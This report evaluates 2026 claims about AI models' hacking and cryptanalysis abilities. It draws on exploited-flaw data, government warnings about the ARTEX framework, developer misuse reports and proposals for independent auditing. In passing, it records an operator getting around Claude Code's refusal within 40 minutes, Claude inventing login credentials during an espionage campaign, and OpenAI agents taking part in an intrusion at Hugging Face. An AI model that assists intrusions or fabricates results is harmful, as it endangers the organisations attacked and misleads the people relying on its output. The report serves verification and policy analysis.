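The errors don't cancel out, because a single condition, such as response time, can decide the outcome. If a company's security staff leave at 6 p.m. on Friday and return at 8 a.m. on Monday, an intruder has 62 hours, which is longer than the median run of either Astra model. For that company, the lack of defenders in Zero Energy makes little difference over a weekend. If another company has people on call who can isolate a machine within an hour, even the fastest run would still have had more than four hours to go at that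 point, and AISI's result can't show whether the attack would have survived the interruption.

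## Have real attacks followed the reported capabilities?

If AI models are as good at attacking software as the tests suggest, evidence of this should eventually appear in attacks on real organisations. Researchers can look for it in catalogues of flaws that attackers have used, and in reports by governments and AI developers on attacks they have investigated.

### Exploited flaws in 2026

Software suppliers and researchers registered more than 100,000 CVEs between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) takes the count from VulnCheck, whose head of coordinated disclosure attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted research. Attackers used only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share Clubic describes as stable.

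If the total number of flaws doubled and the share exploited stayed the same, twice as many flaws would be exploited. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 48,000. If 1.4% were exploited, that would be about 670 flaws, while the same share of 100,000 would be 1,400. The number matters more to security teams than the share because they have to fix individual flaws.

VulnCheck's absolute counts show a smaller increase than that. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, and Clubic, citing The Register, gives 1,363 for 2026 so far. That is 54% more, with six weeks of the year left. The share of registered flaws that were exploited fell from about 1.8% to 1.4% between the two years, because the number of registered flaws grew faster than the number exploited.

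Most of the increase seems to have come after June. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* gives 432 newly exploited flaws for the first half of 2025, and Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives 495 for the first half of 2026. Subtracting these from the longer totals gives the other two rows:

| Period | Newly exploited flaws | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 432 | 72 |
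| July to December 2025 | 452 | 75 |
| January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 868 | 193 |

The jump in the last row may partly reflect a difference in counting. Garrity counts flaws whose exploitation first became known in the period, while the 1,363 covers everything VulnCheck added to its catalogue, which could include older attacks. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several catalogues, including VulnCheck's, showed 674 after eight months. If the counts are comparable, nearly all of the jump came in the eleven weeks after August.

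CISA's much shorter list also grew faster after June. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 82 flaws added in the first half of 2026, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 added by 27 November. A real increase therefore looks likely, but its size is uncertain, and the two lists aren't fully independent because VulnCheck's includes everything on CISA's.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit also depends on whose list a reader uses. For the same six months in which CISA listed 82 exploited flaws, the security company Flashpoint listed 239 and VulnCheck 495. CISA concentrates on software that large organisations use, as Garrity explained on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), whereas VulnCheck also tracks WordPress plugins and attacks on decoy systems. Counts of exploited flaws also include older flaws, while the total they are divided by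 covers only new ones. Only 47.7% of the 884 exploited flaws had 2025 CVE numbers, according to VulnCheck (2026), so attackers used fewer than 1% of that year's new flaws within the year. Zero Day Clock doesn't divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total without making any software less safe.

Attackers may also be getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, similar to the two previous years, and the share they used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity suspects attackers are moving faster but acknowledges that better detection could explain the change.

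Security leaders can't count on the 80 days as a safe period. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five new flaws in a medical-records system within 24 hours of their CVE assignments. VulnCheck saw the attacks on its own decoys, and none of the flaws was on CISA's list.

None of these figures shows whether AI caused the attacks. Garrity checked whether attackers favour flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of these 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 0.8% to 2.2%. By November, attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity attributes to Anthropic.

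This is a poor test of how attackers use AI, because Garrity identified AI-found flaws from public credits, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI doesn't ask for credit. A low rate could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which is what Glasswing is for. Garrity concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest". That was a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but it came before the attacks that governments reported in the autumn.

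### The autumn attacks

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that let a language model plan and carry out an intrusion with ordinary hacking tools. The attackers ran these frameworks with cheap open models or with models they accessed through illegal resellers.

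It is hard to calculate a rate from the NCSC's warning, because UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says only that the centre had recorded "several" such incidents. Investigators will also find a framework more often once they have learned to recognise it. The NCSC's next annual figures will be a better test. In the year to August 2026, before the reported rise, the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

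According to the NCSC, the attackers tried weak passwords and looked for systems that organisations had left exposed. They did not rely on new memory errors or even on known, unpatched flaws. Catalogues of exploited flaws would miss such attacks, so a low count there doesn't show that AI-assisted attacks are rare. The attacks also don't confirm Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, which were about developing exploits, not guessing passwords quickly.

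Attackers are also collecting more passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attempts to steal them from VulnCheck's decoys rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. Attempts to exploit one flaw in a web framework accounted for 68,000 of the October total, so the increase may reflect a few busy scanners more than a general change.

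The British and American warnings both name a framework called ARTEX. Its developer released it in July as an open-source security testing tool and removed it in October after reports of misuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. RedState's *The FBI Just Issued a Chilling Warning About ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an article on a partisan site, reproduces the summary of an FBI alert from 13 November. According to the alert, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

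These are real harms, but the alert's numbers need careful reading. The three-hour figure applies to only some of the intrusions and may not be typical. Researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but this is not a count of attacks, and some of the panels may belong to the security testers the tool was made for. Attempted sign-ins do not necessarily lead to break-ins.

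On 5 December the FBI issued a broader public warning about AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning didn't name the agencies attacked or the people responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI also published 102 internet addresses and other traces of ARTEX, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. Companies can search their own logs for these instead of relying on the FBI's account.

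The most alarming reports are unconfirmed. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* relays a New York Times report that officials suspect hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and systems at the Agriculture Department. US agencies haven't publicly confirmed who was responsible, and China rejects the accusation.

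*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, an increase to at least eight times the daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total is only a rough measure of AI-enabled attacks because it counts all unauthorised access, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports.

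A finding from Google comes closest to what the red-team reports describe. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that, according to Google's threat-intelligence and Mandiant teams, the attackers in at least one operation have AI do all the work of turning a new patch into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues had warned in April that models could speed up this work. One operation is little evidence of how common the practice is, but it is better evidence for shorter patching deadlines than any number of password attacks.

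In October, attackers got early notice of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Details of the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, leaked before the agreed date, and the PHP project had to rush out its fix, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) recounts. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

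Five days is a short time to judge by, and defenders had reacted unusually strongly. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. The quiet during those five days could mean that the flaws were hard to exploit at scale, or that the precautions worked.

### What AI developers report about misuse

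Unlike the police or the victim, AI developers can read what the attacker asked the model to do and how it responded, which may be the only way to tell how much of the work the model did. But they often can't see what happened on the victim's network, and outsiders can't see the developer's logs. A misuse report can therefore be strong evidence of a model's role in one attack but almost no help in estimating how many attacks involve AI.

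Anthropic's best-known case dates from five months before the Mythos announcement. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic said AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. It also said Claude had sometimes invented results, such as login credentials that didn't work.

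The percentage is a share of tasks, so it gives a routine scan the same weight as a decision about whom to attack. An attack can be 90% automated by that measure and still depend on people, who in this case chose the targets and built the system that gave Claude its instructions.

Security researchers immediately criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other defenders could have looked for. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes doubts that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Critics also pointed out that few break-ins succeeded and that the attackers used familiar tools.

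The complaint about indicators was justified, since the FBI has now shown that an agency can publish them for AI-driven attacks. But indicators would only have helped outsiders confirm that the intrusions took place, not the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on Anthropic's logs.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the campaign one of the first "confirmed" cases of its kind but doesn't say who confirmed it. The ARTEX attacks show that attackers can automate most stages of an intrusion, which makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but they are not evidence about what happened in 2025.

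CSIS thinks another case is more typical. A single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The models sped up the search for weaknesses across hundreds of servers, but the operator directed every stage. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the operator had got around the refusal and begun the attack.

Claims about AI's share of attacks need a clear definition of an AI attack. In 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, attributed about 80% of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to AI. The security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins ridiculed it. Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI, without evidence, and included Emotet, malware that had long been inactive. MIT withdrew the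 paper.

Even more careful data can lead readers to confuse attacks by groups that use AI with attacks driven by AI. CSIS cites leaked chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta discussed drafting phishing messages with ChatGPT. The group therefore counts as a user of AI, but its attacks were not necessarily all AI-driven. CSIS also quotes a figure from the security company CrowdStrike, an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. That phrase describes the attackers, so the count could rise even if AI made no difference to most of the attacks.

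### Does the lack of a disaster mean it was hype?

Weeks after the Mythos announcement, some critics argued that a model as dangerous as Anthropic described would already have led to visible disasters. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied to one of them in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (2026). He put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50% and withdrew his earlier claim that it could break into "almost any computer on Earth". But he didn't think the absence of disasters was strong evidence of overstatement. Safeguards might be working, attackers might be slow to change, breaches might still be hidden, or Mythos might be so far ahead that no attacker had a comparable model.

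How much the absence of a disaster counts against a reported capability depends on how likely the capability was to cause one. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability is real. Let *d* be the probability that a real capability would have caused a visible disaster by now, and assume that an exaggerated one would have caused none. If no disaster has occurred, the probability that the capability is real becomes (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). It falls from 50% to 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to 47% if *d* is 10%.

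In spring 2026, *d* was surely low for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. The argument gains force as similar models become available to attackers, so it is stronger in December than it was in May. The possible explanations also predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers lacked access | Mythos Preview was restricted; attackers in the autumn used cheap open models | Attacks with new exploits rise within months of an equally strong open model |
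| Safeguards stopped them | Refusals delayed the operator in Mexico by only 40 minutes | Developers' logs show capable attackers failing, then moving to other models |
| Attackers were slow to adopt it | Weak passwords still got them in | New exploits become more common as organisations fix simpler weaknesses |
| Victims haven't noticed | Spies used a flaw in VMware's vCenter for over two months before a fix | Later investigations date AI-assisted break-ins to spring or summer 2026 |
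| The capability was exaggerated | Few AI-found flaws have appeared in attacks | Attackers with strong, unrestricted models still fail to build new exploits |

Restricted access best explains what happened in the spring, but it is becoming less effective. In mid-2026, AISI measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap has held, an open equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November, though such a large jump might take longer to match. Attackers are also trying to steal access to closed models. VulnCheck's decoys recorded 1,756 attempts to steal AI credentials, including 778 for Claude keys. A stolen key lets an attacker hide behind someone else's account, but it doesn't remove the model's safeguards or give access to a restricted programme.

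Slow adoption fits the autumn attacks well. Criminals have little reason to pay for a new browser exploit while a list of common passwords still works. If slow adoption is the main explanation, companies that fix their simplest weaknesses will be safer for a time, but some attackers will then turn to the harder methods the red-team reports describe.

Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders have verified some of the exploits and AISI has seen later models take over a simulated network. The practical danger could still be exaggerated if real attackers struggle to do what evaluators can. The most useful evidence would be a record of each serious intrusion that shows how the attacker got in, which model did which part of the work, and whether a person had to step in when the model failed. Investigators can often work out how the attacker got in from the victim's systems,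 but they usually need the attacker's server or the model developer's logs to establish the rest.

Undetected breaches are the hardest explanation to rule out, because the evidence arrives late. Google revealed the vCenter campaign only in November, though the attackers had been active since at least early September. Its account doesn't indicate that they used AI, but if AI-assisted spies are equally patient, attacks from 2026 will still be coming to light well into 2027.

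## What would independent verification require?

Break-ins can stay hidden for months, so a security leader can't wait for attacks to show whether an AI developer's report is accurate. The alternative is independent verification by people who can examine the evidence themselves rather than rely on the developer's conclusions. The access they need depends on the claim. Anyone can study a patch to confirm that a flaw existed, but to confirm that a model finds such flaws reliably and cheaply, verifiers need the model or complete records of its successes and failures.

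### Four levels of checking

| Level | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's evidence | Whether the published numbers support the headline | Anything the developer left out or got wrong |
| Checking published artefacts, such as patches, exploit code and proofs | Whether a particular result is real | Failed attempts, cost and human help |
| Repeating a test with one's own access | How often the model succeeds under known conditions | How the developer got its own results |
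| Auditing with non-public information | Whether the developer ran the tests it described and reported them fairly | Records that the developer hides from the auditor |

Careful reading takes little effort and can change how readers interpret a result. Anthropic disclosed that nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits relied on the same two bugs, so readers could tell what the figure of 181 counted without special access. But careful reading may not reveal that a developer ran a test ten times and published only the best result.

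Published artefacts remove some of that dependence. An outsider can install the old version of a program, run the exploit and see whether it works. But the developer still chooses which artefacts to publish, and an outsider can't tell from a hundred working exploits whether the model failed a hundred times or a million.

Outsiders with their own access can also count the failures. XBOW and the UK's AI Security Institute both ran Mythos Preview on targets that Anthropic hadn't picked. But they depended on Anthropic for the model, and testers who received the early version measured a much weaker model than the one Glasswing partners used. Repeating a test can also spoil it for later use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that evaluators who use a developer's ordinary interface hand over their test questions in readable form. The developer could then train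 its next model on those questions, even by accident.

An auditor can look at the developer's internal records to check how many tests it ran and which ones it left out of its report. Audits cost far more than the other checks and need the developer's cooperation, so it makes sense to reserve them for claims that the cheaper checks can't settle.

### What a hash commitment proves

Developers can't publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers. A hash commitment lets them publish something checkable in the meantime. A hash function turns a document of any length into a fixed-length string. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same one. Anthropic uses a function called SHA-3-512 for its ledger, in these steps:

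1. Anthropic records the finding in a structured text file. The file names the project and the version of the code, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and gives the severity ratings so far. It contains only a separate hash of the working demonstration, not the demonstration itself.
2. Anthropic sorts the field names and removes the spaces between fields, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
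3. It computes the hash and publishes it with the date. Outsiders see nothing else at this stage.
4. Once it has sent the report to the maintainers, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date.
5. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the original file.
6. Anyone can then download the file, compute its hash and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

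A match shows that this exact text existed when Anthropic published the hash, so Anthropic couldn't have waited for someone else to reveal a flaw and then written a description to fit. Preparing two versions with the same hash in advance would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by the best known general method, far more than any computer could make. The evidence for the date is weaker because Anthropic runs the ledger. A sceptic would want a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

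A matching hash doesn't show that the text is true, because a file about an imaginary bug would also match. It can't establish that the flaw is serious, since the severity ratings in the file are opinions, or that the flaw is new, since another researcher may have reported it earlier. To answer those questions, someone has to reproduce the flaw, work out what an attacker could do with it and search older reports.

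A dishonest developer could also commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's rules make this harder to hide, because it keeps every hash and labels withdrawn entries. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only a hash and a date. They can't tell whether the bug was false or already known, or whether Anthropic had only edited the description, which creates a new hash and entry. The ledger lists findings, so it also doesn't record searches that found nothing.

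### Cryptography as the favourable case

Outsiders can check claims about cryptography more easily than most hacking claims, because researchers can publish an attack without endangering anyone if it is far too slow to carry out or targets a scheme that nobody uses yet.

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition and had survived two rounds of expert review. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry of that lattice, a way of moving the points that leaves the grid as a whole unchanged. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but hadn't established whether an attacker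 could find one in HAWK.

One cryptographer confirmed the mathematics within an hour. Recovering a full key has to be tested separately, because an attack that is correct on paper may still take too long to run. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, Anthropic estimated that the attack cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which is about 67 million times less and feasible on ordinary computers. Anthropic released demonstration code that, according to The Hacker News (2026), can generate and test fresh HAWK-256 keys. An outsider can therefore create a key that Anthropic has never seen and check whether the attack recovers it.

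Nobody can do that for the larger versions. The estimated number of basic operations required fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Both are still impractical, so only the mathematics supports these estimates.

The most convincing confirmation came from HAWK's designers, who had every reason to defend their scheme but withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. The withdrawal came 17 hours after the public announcement. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so the 17 hours don't show how long they took to check it, as qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

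Anthropic's second result was much harder to verify. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so nobody will ever run it. The model found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic says it is much more confident in a later attack on a weakened form of another cipher, LEA, because researchers can run it on a desktop computer and test it on random keys.

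### The lattice papers of November

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased Claude model. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST issued in 2024 to protect data and signatures against quantum computers. Nobody can test the algorithm by running it. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits said such findings are hard to verify because the machines they need don't exist yet.

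The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that Anthropic's proofs are machine-checked in Lean, a language in which a computer can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust Anthropic or Claude about the steps. People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's summary of it.

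Cryptographers can also check proofs without Lean, though mistakes may go unnoticed for a while. In April 2024, the researcher Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that could have undermined lattice cryptography. Outside experts needed only Chen's paper to find an error, and TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* recounts that they found it in eight days.

Even if the proof is correct, a bank still needs to know whether the attack gives it anything to worry about. For an answer, readers could turn to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers. It concluded that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks on the two standards, and even those are impractical. The new method is faster than the old ones only when the problem is large enough.

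A new attack can be faster than an old one on large problems and still be useless against the keys in use. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, while the new one takes 2 to the power of 1,000 + (log₂ *n*)². At *n* = 2,000, the new attack takes about 2¹¹²⁰ steps instead of 2²⁰⁰⁰, but at *n* = 200 it takes about 2¹⁰⁵⁸ instead of 2²⁰⁰. If the keys in use correspond to the smaller size, the discovery does not affect their owners today.

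Press reports give two figures for what the attack would actually require, and either would make it impossible to carry out. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports a 302-digit number of quantum operations. Since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, both figures probably come from the same estimate, and one outlet may have confused quantum bits with operations.

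The panel wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic had shown the findings to several members beforehand. But the papers are now public, so cryptographers whom Anthropic didn't choose can also check them for mistakes. NIST also reviewed the research and reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. NIST reached the same conclusion as the panel, though it has a stake in its own standards.

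Those conclusions may not last. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon and says the important question is whether they could ever make it feasible to break the real standards. Anthropic reports that it tried to turn the method into a practical threat and couldn't. Lean can't confirm that, because how much a failed search tells us depends on the effort behind it. Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, had already asked AI companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models.

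### Why a proof is easier to check than a price

A reader can check a proof without knowing whether it came from Claude, a professor or a lucky guess, because everything that makes it correct is in the proof. But a claim that a model finds flaws cheaply is about the search, and the finished result contains almost no evidence of how the search went.

Anthropic estimates that the HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing charges. The attack would be just as correct if it had cost ten times as much. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on each of 20 schemes and breaks one. It has spent $2 million for one success, but it could publish the same proof and report the same $100,000 cost as a company that succeeded on its first attempt.

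Anthropic did release some evidence about the search. Its post mentions weaker results, such as improvements of less than tenfold on three other algorithms, and quotes the prompts behind the AES attack. The prompts show that Claude at first declared the problem impossible and that a researcher had to keep pushing it towards harder ideas. These details help readers judge the claim that the model worked "almost entirely autonomously", but they aren't enough to calculate a success rate, because the post doesn't give the total cost of everything Anthropic tried.

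To check the price, outsiders would have to run the same model on a set of targets with a fixed budget and count every failure. Anthropic and academics from several universities have built a public test, CryptanalysisBench, that could supply the targets, but outsiders would still need access to the model.

### Discoveries that nobody outside can examine

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA said that AI companies' recent discoveries had implications for cryptography in use today, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. This claim is more worrying than those in the lattice papers, but the agencies gave much less evidence for it. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that the discoveries are unpublished and separate from Anthropic's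 lattice work.

A security leader can check almost nothing about the discoveries. Biometric Update reports that nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, endorsed the government's guidance the same day. Agreement among rivals is some evidence, but supporting a faster move to new encryption doesn't confirm the discoveries, and some of the companies may have made the discoveries themselves.

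Secrecy may well be justified, since naming a weak algorithm could help attackers before anyone can replace it. The agencies or companies could still publish hashes of the findings, or let a panel of outside cryptographers examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies just before the lattice papers came out. Such a briefing would leave most companies no better informed.

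### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Verification based on confidential evidence is common in other industries. Accountants, for instance, examine a company's private books and publish an opinion on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which outside auditors would get deep, secure access to a developer's non-public information, verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with accepted standards.

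The proposal covers the whole company because an audit of one model can be accurate but misleading. A developer may have an unreleased version that is more dangerous than the one the auditor tested, or may loosen a filter after the audit ends.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Access and duration | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
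|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Concealment; abilities that take unusual skill to bring out | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, staff interviews; at least several months | Cherry-picked results; differences between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
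| AAL-3 | Full access to models and the right to examine anything; several years | Most concealment and serious misstatements | Collusion; tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden projects | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

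For a claim about hacking ability, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can run their own tests but mostly rely on the company's statements for everything else. At AAL-2, they would repeat a sample of the company's tests, check whether the company selected favourable results, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

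Even several million dollars is a small expense for the largest developers, so price is a weak objection to auditing them. Price matters more if audits stay voluntary, because careful companies would then bear costs and delays that careless ones avoid. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want wide participation.

Time is a bigger problem for cyber claims. Much stronger models have followed within months, so one could appear before an AAL-2 audit ends. The proposal would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and let a conclusion lapse when the system changes. That might work for a company's procedures, which change slowly, but it won't make an old measurement of hacking ability apply to a new model.

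Auditors can't prove that they have seen everything. Someone could switch off a safeguard after an audit, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. There are also no agreed criteria to audit against, which could turn audits into box-ticking. Every additional person with access to a model or to unpatched flaws could leak them. Controlled premises and devices reduce that risk but slow the work.

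Some of the proposal's supporters have an interest in it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) describes AVERI as advocating independent audits. Other authors work for organisations that could be paid to carry out such audits. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute isn't trying to become the auditor itself, though it does run pilots.

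In one of those pilots, in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Both sides approved the code, then sent in the model and the test questions in encrypted form, so Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. MINT Research reports that the encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

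The pilot used general safety questions and a small, cheap model that fits on one processor, rather than testing a leading model's hacking ability. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. Google's own services helped certify that the enclave was genuine. The pilot demonstrated a way to run a private test, but AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and no score was made public, so customers learned nothing about how the model performed.

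### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Even an excellent evaluator can have reasons to go easy on a developer, most obviously money. Anthropic, for example, hires the firms that check its vulnerability findings, and firms in that position may worry about losing the next contract. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough if the company can hire a different evaluator next time. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose collapses showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

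AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, though AVERI would find it harder to work without the companies' goodwill. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay into a common fund, or pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. The second idea seems better suited to hacking claims, because auditors couldn't win work by being known for favourable findings, and the whole industry wouldn't have to agree on a fund first.

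Free access to a model can be as valuable to an evaluator as a fee. Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but the UK institute could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic supplied it. A developer can also limit what evaluators examine. After OpenAI's agents were involved in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope the researchers had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Their report could therefore explain much of what happened, but it couldn't explain one of the most important causes.

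Confidentiality also affects people who review a finding before it is public. Anthropic shared the lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Rumours of a far more serious break spread before the results were published. Three reviewers would speak to NPR only anonymously. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, publicly reassured cryptocurrency owners and later asked why that had been left to "random folks like me". Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne argued in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* that there was little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long.

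A short delay lets reviewers catch mistakes, so the two weeks weren't unreasonable in themselves. The failure was that nobody had the authority to say early on that systems in use were safe. An agreement between a developer and its reviewers could allow that statement without releasing technical details.

Developers' own policies don't guarantee much outside scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The policies largely lacked independent oversight, and seven companies scored zero even for internal audit. The scores measure written promises, so a company's practice could be better or worse. But many of the promises were too vague for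 an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, so they are a poor basis for demanding that it let someone repeat a test.

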